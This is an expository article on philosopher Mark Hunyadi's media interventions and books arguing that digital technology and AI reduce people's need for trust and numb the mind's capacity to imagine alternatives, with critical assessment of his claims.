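# Mark Hunyadi's op-eds and interviews on AI and digital life in the French-language media

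## Who Mark Hunyadi is and where he speaks about digital technology

Mark Hunyadi (born 1960) is a Geneva-born philosopher who teaches at UCLouvain, a French-speaking Catholic university in Belgium. In books, press interviews and lectures, and in 2026 through an international appeal, he argues that digital technology, and now artificial intelligence (AI), imposes a way of life (*mode de vie*) on the people who use it. He defines this as the pattern of conduct that a society expects of everyone and that no individual has chosen. He objects to current law and ethics because individual rights protect people against particular wrongs, such as the leak of a medical file, but a government can honour all of those rights while the pattern as a whole keeps spreading.

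### Geneva, Frankfurt, Louvain

Hunyadi's parents fled Hungary four years before he was born, according to the biographical note in *Le Covid nous invite à remettre la confiance au centre* (2021), an interview with him in the French Catholic daily La Croix. He studied in Geneva, Paris and Frankfurt, and worked for two years with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas before taking his doctorate in Geneva in 1995. From 2004 to 2007 he was professor of moral and applied philosophy at Laval University in Quebec. He is professor of social, moral and political philosophy at UCLouvain and belongs to Louvain Bionics, a centre that works on the interface between robotics and medicine.

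He also holds posts closer to the digital economy. *Mark Hunyadi*, a profile on the website of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, lists him as associate professor at Institut Mines-Télécom in Paris, in its chair on the values and policies of personal information. It also lists him as a member of the ethics committee of Orange, the French telecoms operator, and of a joint ethics committee for four French research institutes in agriculture, marine science and development. He therefore advises a digital operator while criticizing such companies, and has direct experience of the institutional ethics he considers too narrow. According to the profile, he also writes regularly on philosophy for the literary supplement of the Swiss daily *Le Temps*.

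Hunyadi's first books, *La vertu du conflit* (1995) and *L'art de l'exclusion* (2000), are works of moral and political philosophy. He first turned to technology in 2004 with *Je est un clone*, on the challenge that biotechnology poses to ethics. He then published two books on morality and context, in 2009 and 2012, and in 2014 edited a volume on Axel Honneth, then the best-known heir of the Frankfurt School.

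The Frankfurt School is a line of German social thinkers that began around Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno at Frankfurt's Institute for Social Research in the 1930s. They called their work critical theory. Besides describing how a society works, as ordinary social theory does, critical theory examines whom that society dominates and how, to help people free themselves. It is especially concerned with domination that people do not experience as domination because it works through their own habits and wants. Habermas, the leading figure of the second generation, worried above all about money and administrative power spreading into areas of life that depend on people reaching an understanding.

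Hunyadi keeps much of this. He writes of the digital "colonisation" of existence, a term close to Habermas's own. His 2024 book, *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain*, describes individual reason as an organ of adaptation, since people reach their goals only by adopting the means their society provides and the logic that comes with them. Horkheimer had similarly complained that reason calculates means and no longer examines ends. Hunyadi departs from his teacher Habermas on liberalism. He thinks contemporary liberal thought has become entrenched in defending individual rights and freedoms, and he told La Croix that the great theorists of social order "from Hobbes to Habermas" had hardly treated trust at all.

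In *Faire confiance à la confiance*, Hunyadi (2023) traces this liberalism to the fourteenth-century nominalists, who held that only individual things exist and that general terms such as "humanity" are names in our heads. They also argued that if God is all-powerful, no prior essence or standard of goodness can have bound him when he made the world, so things are good because he wills them. According to Hunyadi, modern thinkers then transferred that sovereign will to human beings, who set their own ends and owe nothing to a natural order. He finds the same doctrine in Margaret Thatcher's 1987 remark that there is no such thing as society.

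He admits that the step to Thatcher is a shortcut, and a genealogy covering seven centuries is hard to test. But little in his public argument depends on it. A reader can doubt that William of Ockham's ideas had much to do with the smartphone and still agree that an ethics of individual rights overlooks something. Hunyadi does not want to abolish the individual. He mentions two other individualisms with approval, the young Marx's, in which people flourish through their relations with others and the world, and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's, in which a person's identity comes out of conversation with others.

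### The books, 2015 to 2024

Hunyadi develops the argument he makes in the newspapers across six books. The first, *La Tyrannie des modes de vie* (2015), is subtitled "on the moral paradox of our time". The paradox is that societies that take great care over individual choice give people almost no say over the ways of life within which they choose.

Hunyadi uses "lifestyle" to mean a way of living that people do not choose, which is nearly the opposite of its usual English sense. His later examples include banking, taxes, dealings with the administration and complaints to a court, which increasingly require people to use a digital portal, sometimes with no alternative. Anyone may refuse a given application, but refusing it does not determine whether the tax office keeps a counter open. *A Declaration, what for?*, a text from Rise for the Mind, the campaign he now leads, describes the "type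 of existence" that technology brings with it as functional behaviour that follows settings fixed by machines and is in principle compatible with every currently recognised individual right.

One may object that nobody voted for earlier technologies, such as the car, either. Hunyadi concedes the point in the 2024 book, where he writes that the washing machine, the car and the mobile phone all had lasting effects on society as a whole, and that every tool makes its user conform to it. His claim about digital technology therefore has to rest on its reach. He says it has become the universal intermediary between people and their surroundings, their possessions, one another, public institutions and even their own bodies. That claim is about degree, and it can be tested against evidence in a way that the word "tyranny" cannot.

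Hunyadi turned directly to technology in *Le Temps du posthumanisme* (2018). Posthumanism is the view that humans can and should improve themselves by merging with machines. Hunyadi finds it fanciful and often dishonest, but he is more interested in its effect. He says technology companies spread it, and that it persuades people that technology's dominance is desirable and in any case unavoidable, even when they believe none of its predictions.

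These companies are the main actors in what he calls digital capitalism (*capitalisme numérique*), an economy in which private firms profit from the data and attention of people using digital tools. As he explained to La Croix, each tool has two purposes. The user wants a service, such as finding a good restaurant, and the operator wants the data and metadata that the search leaves behind, which it uses for profit without the user's knowledge. Hunyadi insists that this is the proper target of criticism and that he is no technophobe. He says digital services spread because they do their job well, both for diabetics and for mushroom hunters.

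Hunyadi thinks people go along with this system because it gives them pleasure. *Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal* (Hunyadi, 2019), an essay for the French review *Esprit*, sets the bearer of rights beside a "libidinal" subject, who is moved by pleasure. *5G à toute vitesse vers le désastre ?* (Laure de Hesselle, 2020), a dossier for the Belgian magazine *Imagine*, quotes him on "libidinal capitalism", his earlier name for the system, which people join through pleasure, passively and by default. He sees its tools as pleasant, smooth and designed to remove the moment of hesitation in which a person might judge, whether the choice concerns toothpaste or which news to believe. He expects so little from consent because people already give it, without being forced into surveillance.

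In the 2024 book, Hunyadi sums up his diagnosis in what he calls the syllogism of Silicon: technology has a greater hold on human life than ever, the market now steers technology in place of the old dynamic of adaptation to an environment, and therefore private technology giants set the agenda for the human condition. He adds that the argument has no authority in reason and only describes how things stand, and that it could come true because people believe it.

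The second premise is the weak one because it leaves out the state. In de Hesselle's own dossier, the Brussels economist Nicolas van Zeebroeck describes the Chinese internet as part of a vital political infrastructure and a tool of control, which "digital capitalism" does not describe well. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Cannes Declaration* (2026), which Hunyadi later signed, is more careful. It identifies the gravest risk as a very small number of "private or state actors" coming to steer what hundreds of millions of people perceive and think.

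In the four remaining books, Hunyadi moves from diagnosis towards remedy. *Au début est la confiance* (November 2020) presents trust as a wager on how things, people and institutions will behave, one that every action involves. *Le Second âge de l'individu* (2023) is subtitled "for a new emancipation". The first emancipation gave individuals their rights, and he now looks for one that would protect their minds. The *Our Teams* page of the Rise for the Mind campaign lists the book as the first of his two works on a declaration of the rights of the human mind.

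*Faire confiance à la confiance*, also from 2023, is a short version of the trust theory for a series that the Fondation Danielle Mitterrand, a French foundation, created for "those who want to change the world". In it, he suggests that an individualism built on the will is the common source of climate change, the exhaustion of natural resources, growing inequality and the digital hold on minds, all crises that no single person or state controls. He calls this a background hypothesis, which is apt because each of these crises would need its own argument. In the *Déclaration* (2024), he proposes making the human mind part of the common heritage of humanity, a legal status that states gave to the deep seabed in 1982.

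### Interviews, lectures and appeals

Until 2021, other people mostly chose the occasions on which Hunyadi spoke. *Imagine* was preparing an issue on 5G, the new mobile network standard, while Belgium had no full federal government to push it through. Pascal Martin, of the Brussels daily *Le Soir*, approached him a year into the pandemic, when lockdown and telework were wearing Belgians down. *La Croix* included him in a summer series on meeting again after the health crisis. The Institut catholique de Paris (ICP), a Catholic university, then invited him to a seminar on education and care in the digital age and put the recording online (ICP, *Réécouter la conférence de Mark Hunyadi*, 2021).

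In 2026 Hunyadi spoke out on his own initiative through *AI*, an open letter from the campaign Rise for the Mind. The letter calls on readers to protect the "sovereignty of the human mind", meaning the mind's control over itself among digital systems. The campaign also posted the French text under Hunyadi's name on the petition site Change.org.

| Date | Piece | Kind | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
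| March 2019 | Hunyadi, "Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal", *Esprit* | Essay in a review | The hold of digital technology on society |
| March–April 2020 | de Hesselle, "5G à toute vitesse vers le désastre ?", *Imagine* | Quotations in a magazine dossier | Belgium's plans for 5G |
| 5 March 2021 | Martin, "Le télétravail nous livre à la machine", *Le Soir* | Newspaper interview | Lockdown and telework |
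| 24 August 2021 | La Croix, "Le Covid nous invite à remettre la confiance au centre" | Newspaper interview | Summer series after the health crisis |
| 8 December 2021 | ICP, "La vie numérique de l'esprit" | Lecture, with recording | University seminar on education and care |
| March 2026 | Global Solutions Initiative, "Cannes Declaration" | Collective declaration, which he signed | Meeting in Cannes on AI and persuasion |
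| 2026 | Rise for the Mind, "AI: Let Us Rise to Protect the Sovereignty of the Human Mind" | Open letter and petition | Launch of his campaign |

The two newspaper interviews of 2021 are about trust, which their timing helps explain. *Le Soir* printed its interview four months after Hunyadi's book on trust came out, and the pandemic had given him an example that every reader knew, the sudden need to disinfect one's hands after touching ordinary objects. By December of that year the subject had changed. ICP's summary of the lecture still begins with people's relations to objects, other people and institutions, which trust holds together, but now "the life of the mind" is at stake when technology replaces those relations.

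The change was more gradual than the titles suggest. Hunyadi (2020) had already argued in the *Revue française d'éthique appliquée* that digital technology organises people's past, present and future and replaces the possible with the predictable. This thesis about minds appeared in the same year as the trust book.

Hunyadi was also calling for an institution before the declaration. In the 5G dossier of 2020, he told de Hesselle that states were overwhelmed and that only a supranational body could change the balance of power. He called the idea utopian but considered it the only realistic one. A year later, he welcomed European regulation of the big American platforms in *Le Soir* but complained that it stayed within the logic of the market, and he told La Croix that no political institution could match the platforms' power. In 2020 he wanted new institutions to deal with the extraction and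 sale of data, but by 2024 he wanted the law to protect the mind itself.

Hunyadi's tone has changed along with his subject. The English open letter of 2026 contains neither the word "trust" nor the word "capitalism". It acknowledges the "immense real and potential benefits" of the new technology and disclaims any wish to slow innovation. His associates may be part of the reason, since it would have been harder to ask them to sign an attack on digital capitalism. The campaign's steering committee includes the founder of a consultancy and a former human-resources director at L'Oréal. Its scientific committee includes engineers, media specialists and van Zeebroeck, who in the 2020 dossier had seen some use for 5G in industry and logistics. Re-Imagine Europa's *Cannes Declaration Safeguarding the Sovereignty of the Mind in the AI Era* lists among its signatories both Hunyadi and Francesca Rossi,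 who leads work on AI ethics at IBM.

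## Digital technology makes trust unnecessary

In interviews with *Le Soir* (5 March 2021) and *La Croix* (24 August 2021), Hunyadi argued that digital technology leaves people with less and less need to trust. Trust, for him, is the wager that every action involves, and digital services remove much of the uncertainty from it. Users therefore come to depend on technical security instead of trust, and they run their lives from a kind of cockpit, with little reason to deal with anyone outside it.

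He had been working on this for some years. In *Les labels, « signes de confiance »*, a lecture on quality labels for the handling of personal data, Hunyadi (2018) found it odd that people trust every day but rarely bother to define what they are doing. Six days after the *Le Soir* interview, he explained his "unified theory of trust" at *Conference Au début est la confiance* (2021), which the Chair of Values and Policies of Personal Information held to mark the release of his book.

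### Every action as a wager

Hunyadi's standard example of trust is a driver who knows nothing about the person in the oncoming car. That person may be drunk or looking at a phone, but the driver keeps going, counting on the other car to stay in its lane. In *Faire confiance à la confiance*, Hunyadi calls this an "expectation of behaviour" and defines trust as a wager on such expectations.

By this definition, trust is more than belief. A guest may believe that a chair is solid, but trusts it only by sitting down. Trust also differs from calculating a risk, since someone who works out the odds of a collision has not yet taken the risk. Hunyadi uses this distinction to criticize economists, who he thinks treat trust as a problem of managing risk.

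The definition is also very wide. Saving money is a wager on the currency's future value, and crossing a room is a wager that the floor will hold. People are unaware of most of these wagers, and Hunyadi revives an old French word, *fiance*, for this kind of trust. They notice it when it fails, as when someone lifts a foot for a stair that is not there. The pandemic had the same effect on a large scale, and people who put on gloves to touch a door handle then had to trust the gloves.

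Many philosophers would call most of this "reliance" and keep the word "trust" for relations between persons, because only a person can betray. Annette Baier, whom Hunyadi cites, ties trust to being vulnerable to someone else. The Swiss organisation ethix applies a similar distinction to AI in a set of slides, arguing that only a being capable of autonomy can be trusted, so users rely on an AI tool without trusting it. Hunyadi thinks restricting trust in this way comes from the individualism he is attacking. If trust arises only in occasional risky dealings with others, people can keep imagining that the rest of what they do depends on their own will.

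### The friend and the algorithm

Hunyadi gave La Croix the example of a person who wants a good hotel, holiday or restaurant. With digital tools, this person is almost sure to get one without having to trust past experience or friends' advice.

Suppose someone is looking for a restaurant in an unfamiliar town and calls a friend who used to live there. The friend may have strange tastes or out-of-date information, and the caller has to decide how much that matters. A bad dinner will teach the caller something about both the restaurant and the friend. With a recommendation site, the same person compares scores that software has compiled from several hundred strangers' ratings. A bad dinner now leads to a one-star review or a request for a refund. Hunyadi calls this kind of disappointment, in which no one has broken their word, a technical incident that people quickly excuse, repair or compensate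 for.

In *Au début est la confiance*, Hunyadi (2020) describes users of such sites as calculating their future pleasure from the pleasures others have recorded, which saves them the effort of forming an opinion. He grants that they still need some judgement to choose between sites and decide which reviews to believe. He ended the example in *La Croix* by saying that it is enough to trust the algorithms, which fits awkwardly with the claim that digital technology makes trust unnecessary.

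He sees the same design in other systems. Sales platforms publish ratings so that sellers who cheat will lose their reputation. The platforms' makers call these ratings "trust" devices, but Hunyadi objects that they rest on general distrust. Bitcoin's designers wanted payments that required no trust in banks, so they had thousands of computers verify each transaction. But bitcoin users must still trust the system as a whole.

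Hunyadi calls the person who lives this way the cockpit individual, a solitary pilot who steers by the information on the screens and contacts other people only when there is something to gain. He had been using the image before the pandemic, and he writes that lockdown turned the metaphor into a reality. He considers it a false account of what human beings are. Even a real pilot needs the control tower, the instruments and the accumulated knowledge that keeps the aircraft up, and Hunyadi told *La Croix* that every life rests on a mille-feuille of trust. The image can still describe how people increasingly organise their days.

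### Telework

In *Le Soir*, Martin pressed him mainly on telework. Asked whether people working from home were becoming cogs in a machine, Hunyadi replied that everyone is always part of the machine, since nobody can step outside the world, and that what matters is a person's position in it. Remote work, he said, no longer brings people together or helps them flourish, and amounts to completing a task. The worker depends on a system whose settings are chosen by others, who also decide what it will require. Because everything in the cockpit is functional and secure, people no longer face trials or failures, and so lose the experience they would gain by rubbing up against the world.

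Hunyadi called telework a metaphor for the hold of digital capitalism. The metaphor works well enough, but it is a thin description of work, since office staff also follow procedures and use software that other people configured. In his 2023 book, Hunyadi describes the employee who obeys a manager as acting more out of respect for a power relation than for the sake of the task. Telework takes away the company of colleagues, but it could even require more trust rather than less, since a manager cannot see the staff unless the firm installs software to watch them. Hunyadi was also speaking a year into compulsory confinement, so it is hard to tell how much of the misery came from the screen and how much from being forbidden to leave the house.

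Much of the *Le Soir* interview concerns the government. Hunyadi accused the Belgian authorities of paternalism and said they did not return the trust that citizens placed in them. He thought people could understand and respect the health measures if someone explained them, and said Sweden had partly taken this approach. Here he uses trust in the everyday sense of confidence in someone's good sense, and complains that there is too little of it. His complaint about digital technology is instead that it lets people manage without trust.

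### Tools with two purposes

Hunyadi also holds that digital tools break the most basic rules of trust, because they serve the operator's desire for data as well as the user's aim. A person who wagers on a tool expects it to do a certain job, but the operator is also using it for another that the person cannot see.

For the details, Hunyadi relies on Shoshana Zuboff, the American author of a book on "surveillance capitalism". Companies record far more than they need to run a service, including how many exclamation marks people put in their messages, how they type and how they play games. They use this surplus to predict behaviour and sell the predictions. In the 2020 book, Hunyadi also cites an example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The American insurer Allstate developed an algorithm to estimate how likely a customer was to look for a better price online, and it charged more to those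 who seemed unlikely to look.

Hunyadi goes further and overstates his case when he writes that, for the first time in history, people have tools that are not made for the use they make of them. Commercial television gave viewers programmes and sold their attention to advertisers, and supermarket loyalty cards, which he mentions elsewhere, recorded purchases long before the smartphone. Digital operators differ in that they collect data through use itself, in much finer detail, and across nearly everything a person does. He told *La Croix* that disputes over health data during the pandemic had at least made the tools' double purpose easier to see.

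This part of the argument is in tension with the claim that trust is becoming unnecessary, because an operator can abuse users' trust only if they still trust it.

### Destroyed, bypassed or moved

Hunyadi gave conflicting accounts of what happens to trust in the two interviews. In March, he told *Le Soir* that digital technology would "continue to destroy trust" in favour of the feeling of security that the cockpit provides. In August, he told *La Croix* that it bypasses trust rather than destroying it. He added that trust cannot be eliminated, and that the spread of digital technology presupposes a gigantic transfer of trust to technology.

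The August version is his considered view. It matches the 2020 book, in which Hunyadi writes that securing an action by technical means makes trust useless and obsolete for that action, and the 2023 book, in which he insists that people do not trust less but have less need to. "Destroy" seems to be loose wording in conversation, and elsewhere in the same interview he says more carefully that society increasingly dispenses with relations of trust.

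He calls the process a "tendential fall in the rate of trust", after Marx's tendency of the rate of profit to fall. In both interviews he rejected the interpretation that people are growing more suspicious, although the phrase suggests it. He told *Le Soir* that there is no general crisis of trust comparable to an oil crisis, only local crises of trust in particular institutions or politicians. In his books he complains that writers on the "society of distrust" never define the trust they say is missing.

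Hunyadi thinks better technology turns conscious trust in people into *fiance*, an unthinking trust in the system. He works through three cases. In an online purchase, buyers mostly count on the goods arriving as described, and they learn whether the seller was honest only from the delivery. In a search for information, people count on the system as a whole. In a conversation with a stranger, identity may not matter, but once the two plan to meet or do something together, trust between people necessarily comes back.

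By his own definition, trust has not become unnecessary. He says that the buyer's click is an act of trust, and if sitting on a chair counts as a wager, so does booking a room through an app that hardly ever fails. The trust that people consciously place in one another does shrink. The narrower definition he rejects, under which nobody can trust a machine, would give him a starker conclusion. By that definition, the diner who consults an app instead of a friend has replaced trust with mere reliance, and "destroy" is closer to the truth.

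The transfer of trust also gives Hunyadi a better reason for concern than the fall in trust does, because few users can inspect a platform the way a caller can question a friend. He borrows a point from the philosopher Laurent Jaffro. When icons and the mouse replaced typed commands on personal computers, ordinary people could use machines they did not understand, and a wide gap opened between what users and administrators know. Users of such a system trust it blindly, which gives power to those who run it.

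### Ratings and trust in strangers

Defenders of the sharing economy argue the opposite, that profiles, identity checks and reviews let people trust many strangers almost immediately, when they used to trust only those they knew.

A host who gives a stranger with good reviews the keys to their home is making a wager in exactly Hunyadi's sense. The reviews give the host a reason to trust the guest, but the trust is still real, as it is when a diner acts on a friend's word. Hunyadi's 2023 book lists reputation and labels among the things that can move a person to trust, alongside habit, affection and a promise. That list counts against a reply he could make, that the rating largely settles the decision and the host is trusting the score.

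A survey of how much people trust one another could not test Hunyadi's claim, which is about how much they need to. People might trust one another a great deal but seldom have to rely on that trust. Researchers would instead have to follow what people do when a service becomes available, for instance whether they stop asking friends for advice, and whether they find it harder to rely on others when the service is down. His claim is most plausible where an app replaces something people used to ask each other, and weaker where a platform leads to dealings that would not otherwise have happened, such as a night in a stranger's spare room.

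Hunyadi mostly fears where this tendency leads. He asked the readers of *La Croix* to imagine a world in which trusting another person has become a marginal experience, perhaps one people pay for because they want the thrill of the wager, as sedentary people now pay to pedal in a gym. He recommended teaching children about digital technology, disconnecting regularly and keeping some dealings with the world off the screen, but he thought these measures fell far short of what a revolution on this scale requires.

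## AI changes how people think and act

In December 2021, Hunyadi lectured at the Institut catholique de Paris on what happens to the mind when technology comes between people and the world. In its summary, the institute described the stakes as "a new economy of psychic life". He developed the idea in the first chapters of his 2024 book and brought it to a wider public in the 2026 petition.

Hunyadi argues that people must conform to a technical system before they can do anything through it, and that they do this so often that it shapes how they reason. Because the system answers every request immediately, they also lose the habit of imagining anything beyond what it offers. He developed most of this argument before ChatGPT appeared, and some parts of it fit generative AI better than others.

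### The cash machine

Hunyadi calls it a major anthropological fact that people must now obey machines before they can reach their own goals. In the 2024 book, he imagines someone who expects a cash machine to hand over money in return for a nice smile. This person will leave with nothing, because getting cash takes a card, a code and the right buttons in the order the bank has chosen. Online services require more, including a device, a subscription, passwords, a profile and boxes to fill in. Martin wrote in his introduction to the 2021 *Le Soir* interview that people had never before given themselves up so fully to the "machine" in exchange for the security it promises.

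Hunyadi calls individual reason an organ of adaptation. At a cash machine, for example, being rational means following steps that someone else has already set, though people like to think of reason as the ability to find a way to their goals. He even considers "disruptive" technology conservative, because constant innovation keeps everyone busy catching up and leaves no time to ask where it is going.

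The example supports only part of this. Customers have to follow the cash machine's steps to withdraw money, but they can do what they like with the money, and they can use the machine at midnight, when the branch is shut. A bank clerk would also have asked for identification, but a customer who had forgotten the card could have explained the problem, and a smile might have helped. The machine doesn't allow such exceptions. To conclude that this changes how people think, Hunyadi has to assume that they carry the habit of conforming into the rest of their lives, a habit he describes but doesn't measure.

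He uses the same reasoning against the view that technology is neutral and only its uses can be good or bad. Someone who hammers in a nail also acquires the ability to hammer in nails, and with it new goals. Every tool changes how people inhabit the world, whatever they intend to do with it. Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) start their conversation about AI in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* from a similar idea, Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either.

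But a technology that is not neutral may also change people for the better. In *Condition de l'homme numérique*, Hunyadi (2018) wrote that using a hammer makes people aware of new things they can do. He has to explain why conforming to a computer should shrink a person's world if conforming to a hammer can enlarge it.

### What is new about digital technology

Hunyadi (2020) argued in *L’idée d’un droit à un avenir ouvert* that digital technology is more than a system or even an environment, because it has become people's relation to the world itself. He was replying to Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of the "technical system", who thought that computing fitted into the system that already existed. Hunyadi later expressed the same idea with the term "technology of the mind". He uses this name mainly because such technologies accustom people to a world in which everything appears as information,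 ready to serve some purpose. They also take over mental work like calculating and writing, but he considers that a superficial reason for the name.

Hunyadi is right not to rest his case on machines doing mental work, since they have long done so. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, uses "AI" for any relationship in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive labour. This includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced knocker-uppers, people paid to wake others for work. Guest then asks whether a given technology enhances human thinking, replaces it harmlessly or displaces it in a way that harms people. Hunyadi distrusts this sort of case-by-case assessment because each application might pass while their combined effect goes unexamined.

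The 2026 petition, *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l’esprit humain*, describes digital technology combined with AI as something new, a "metatechnology" that can absorb all other technologies, amplify their effects and spread into every sphere of life. Electricity comes close to meeting that definition, so the petition's more telling point is that digital interfaces organise behaviour and guide choices, which electricity does not do.

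In the 2024 book, Hunyadi concedes that his term "technology of the mind" is no truer or more plausible than other descriptions, such as "universal tool for processing information". He prefers it because it brings out what he thinks people should care about most. Evidence couldn't refute a label chosen for that reason, though it could show whether digital technology weakens the mind in the way he fears.

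### Social networks and convenience

In the 2018 article, Hunyadi attributes the spread of digital tools to a "principle of convenience", by which people choose whatever requires the least mental, physical and material effort. They may have good objections to handing over their data, but these seldom outweigh the convenience.

He then tries to fit social networks into the philosopher Hannah Arendt's division of active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive and has to be repeated, like making bread. Work produces things that last, such as a house, and action is what people do together in public through speech. Scrolling and "liking" belong to none of these, so Hunyadi adds a fourth category, "occupation", partly in the military sense, because he thinks these activities fill a person's mental space as an army occupies foreign territory. He says many messages serve only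 to show that the sender is there. That is true of many greetings, but he undervalues them, since friendships depend a good deal on people letting each other know they are there.

In his 2024 book, Hunyadi writes, with some exaggeration, that instant messaging has made a late reply an offence and silence an insult. This is a way of life in his sense, and it has nothing to do with leaked data. He says it affects "mental intimacy", the particular way each person experiences the world. Privacy protects things a person would rather hide, but mental intimacy contains no secrets and is more like the tone of a piece of music.

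### What Hunyadi means by the mind

Hunyadi explains the mind by contrast with cybernetics, the science of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded around the Second World War. Cybernetics describes machines, animals and people in the same terms, as systems that take in information, act on it, and correct their course according to the results. A thermostat set to 19 degrees does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

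Hunyadi thinks digital systems treat their users in the same way. In his example, he is planning a bicycle ride with his daughter, and the system uses his location to offer him a good deal on a fishing rod along the route. He is both a source of information and a target, who is expected to respond by buying.

A thermostat can keep a room at 19 degrees, but a person has to choose that temperature, which means wanting one that the room does not yet have. Hunyadi calls this ability to be guided by what does not exist "counterfactuality" and considers it central to the mind. People who want to cross a street picture themselves on the other side. A cook has an idea of a good omelette before breaking the eggs. Regret, hope, moral criticism and scientific hypotheses all need the same ability. By "mind" he means the activity of relating what is to what could be or ought to be, not the brain or a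 store of beliefs.

Hunyadi does not think digital technology can destroy this ability, since people who lacked it would be robots. But he fears that the ability goes numb, like an unused muscle. A researcher who finds any article in a few clicks and a doctor who gets instant help with a diagnosis pick up the same habit of immediate satisfaction as shoppers. Hunyadi concludes that criticizing digital capitalism is not enough, a position that goes well beyond his complaints about data and profit in his 2020 and 2021 interviews.

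The researcher is an awkward example for Hunyadi, because someone who spends less time fetching articles may spend more time on the questions they raise, which are the counterfactual part of the job. An unused muscle wastes away, but people can use the effort they save for other things.

Hunyadi cites as evidence a survey of 21,000 people on screen addiction, which the French health observatory Pro BTP published in January 2024. It covers habits such as waking up with a smartphone or keeping it on the table at meals, and links having more of these habits to isolation, poor sleep and lapses of attention. These are real harms, and they suggest that many people struggle to put their phones down. The survey does not measure whether those people have become less able to imagine something different.

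### The predictable and the possible

In the 2020 article, Hunyadi makes a similar argument about time. Travellers explore when they use a paper map, but with GPS they follow the result of a calculation. Hunyadi calls GPS a brilliant invention and would not object if this relation to the future were limited to transport, but he thinks it is becoming the norm for action in general as digital systems replace the possible with the predictable.

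Hunyadi gives several examples of calculation replacing spontaneity. Online procedures set the next step, ratings and recommendations summarize what other people have thought worth doing, and targeted advertising offers people more of what they have already done. In each case, he says, a person's next action becomes a response to a ready-made offer. This also suits governments, because administrations value predictability and make decisions based on what their indicators can forecast in the short term.

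Prediction alone does not close off the future. A weather forecast gives people more options, and a driver using GPS still chooses the destination, perhaps one that would be too hard to find with a map. Hunyadi's argument works better for a social network's feed, where the operator uses predictions to decide what users see next, and users may have had nothing particular in mind. But even a feed's recommendation can introduce someone to music they would never have looked for. Whether prediction narrows people's lives depends on the operator's goal, and a company that wants to keep users watching has little reason to send them elsewhere.

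Hunyadi thinks the way technology companies talk also closes off the future. He calls this "futurism", which means speaking about the future in the future tense, for example by saying that in five years everyone will do this and machines will do that. Nobody can refute such statements when they are made, and he thinks they intimidate people into skipping the debate about what they want. He considers posthumanism the extreme case because it treats the future of humanity as simply the future of technology.

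This criticism does not show that a forecast is wrong, since someone with something to sell can still be right about what machines will be able to do. Hunyadi himself was struck by how far generative AI had come. He has a stronger case when he objects to moving from "this will be possible" to "everyone will have to live with it", which is a political decision.

### The syllogism of Silicon

Hunyadi uses his "syllogism of Silicon" to explain why people listen so indulgently when entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg talk about the destiny of the species. The first premise is that technology has a hold on human life. He writes that it used to help a naturally weak animal and has now become that animal's habitat, like a second crust on the earth. The second premise is that the market has a hold on technology. He grants that humans have always used tools to change their surroundings,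 but says that technology's sudden acceleration came alongside capitalism. He concludes that private technology giants have power over humanity's future. He presents this as a description of the current situation, not as a valid proof, so people could still change it.

The claim that tech giants dictate the agenda is incomplete as a description, because companies have to respond to competitors and customers, and none of them may get the future it wanted. It also fits poorly with Hunyadi's idea of a way of life, which no individual has chosen. People came to expect instant replies, for example, without any company decreeing it. If the giants dictated the agenda, the remedy would be to break them up or regulate them, but if the pattern emerges from everyone's convenience, it could survive their disappearance. Hunyadi's book also mentions states that digitise their citizens' lives, for instance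 through the European digital identity wallet planned for 2027.

### Generative AI

René Descartes thought that people would always be able to tell a machine from a human by its use of language. An automaton might utter a few words, but people would soon notice that it did not understand what they said to it. Hunyadi writes that generative AI such as ChatGPT has spectacularly crossed this barrier, and that a few questions are unlikely to expose it as a machine. It looks nothing like a human being, but it now appears to perform as well as one, and in many respects better.

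Hunyadi does not conclude that AI has a mind. He says intelligence lies more in asking good questions than in producing answers, and that AI can by design only process what it is given. This part of the book is dated. AI systems working on a hard problem now form hypotheses, set themselves intermediate goals and drop approaches that fail, which is hard to describe as only processing what they are given. People still usually set the overall task. His worry about human minds does not depend on the limits of machines, because more capable machines leave their users with less that they need to do themselves.

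Hunyadi also thinks AI could open up unexplored possibilities and help the human mind flourish as never before. But he thinks people mostly use it to pursue economic growth or to impose a rationalised organisation of society on everyone, and that both strengthen technocratic power. As evidence, he says that anyone can see things going this way, which will not persuade readers who see things differently.

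Chatbots complicate Hunyadi's argument about conformity because they adapt to users by accepting ordinary language. A user can misspell words, make half-formed requests, change their mind, and explain a problem much as they would to a bank clerk. Users still need an account and a device, and they still give the operator data, but they no longer have to translate what they want into boxes and menus.

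Hunyadi describes a digital world that can carry out anyone's wish as soon as they put it into words, which fits a chatbot far better than a cash machine. He calls ChatGPT a technology of the mind "of the first degree" because it takes over the production of new and meaningful texts, and he fears its users will become consumers of mental work done on demand. The trouble with generative AI is that it does what people ask too well, which weakens the claim that people must obey machines and strengthens the claim that their minds go numb.

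### When AI works as intended

The worry that AI changes how people think and act is different from the fear of losing control of it. Storchan (2026), in *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, presents the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who warns that people are creating something able to replace or even destroy them. In March 2023, Musk and others signed an open letter on the danger that "digital minds" might pose to humanity's future. The French online review La Vie des idées (2025) treats that letter as part of the kind of mythology about intelligent machines that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon criticized in the 1960s.

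The danger Hunyadi describes can arise even when AI systems work properly and have no aims of their own. If engineers could make every AI system do exactly what its user asked, that would remove the main reason to fear losing control of AI, but Hunyadi would have more reason to worry because the systems would be even more convenient. He compares digital life to a giant hamster wheel that nobody wants to slow down because it works so well.

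The two views are compatible. They may even support each other, because people who have stopped practising a skill are less able to notice a machine's mistakes.

### How to test the claim

Schools would be a good place to look for evidence, since an AI tutor could either make pupils think or do their thinking for them. Researchers could give a tutor to randomly chosen classes, but comparing their marks with those of other classes would not measure counterfactuality. Marks can rise or fall without any change in pupils' imagination or in how many questions of their own they ask. A closer test would let people work with AI for months, take it away, and then count the hypotheses or plans they came up with unprompted, compared with a group that had worked without it.

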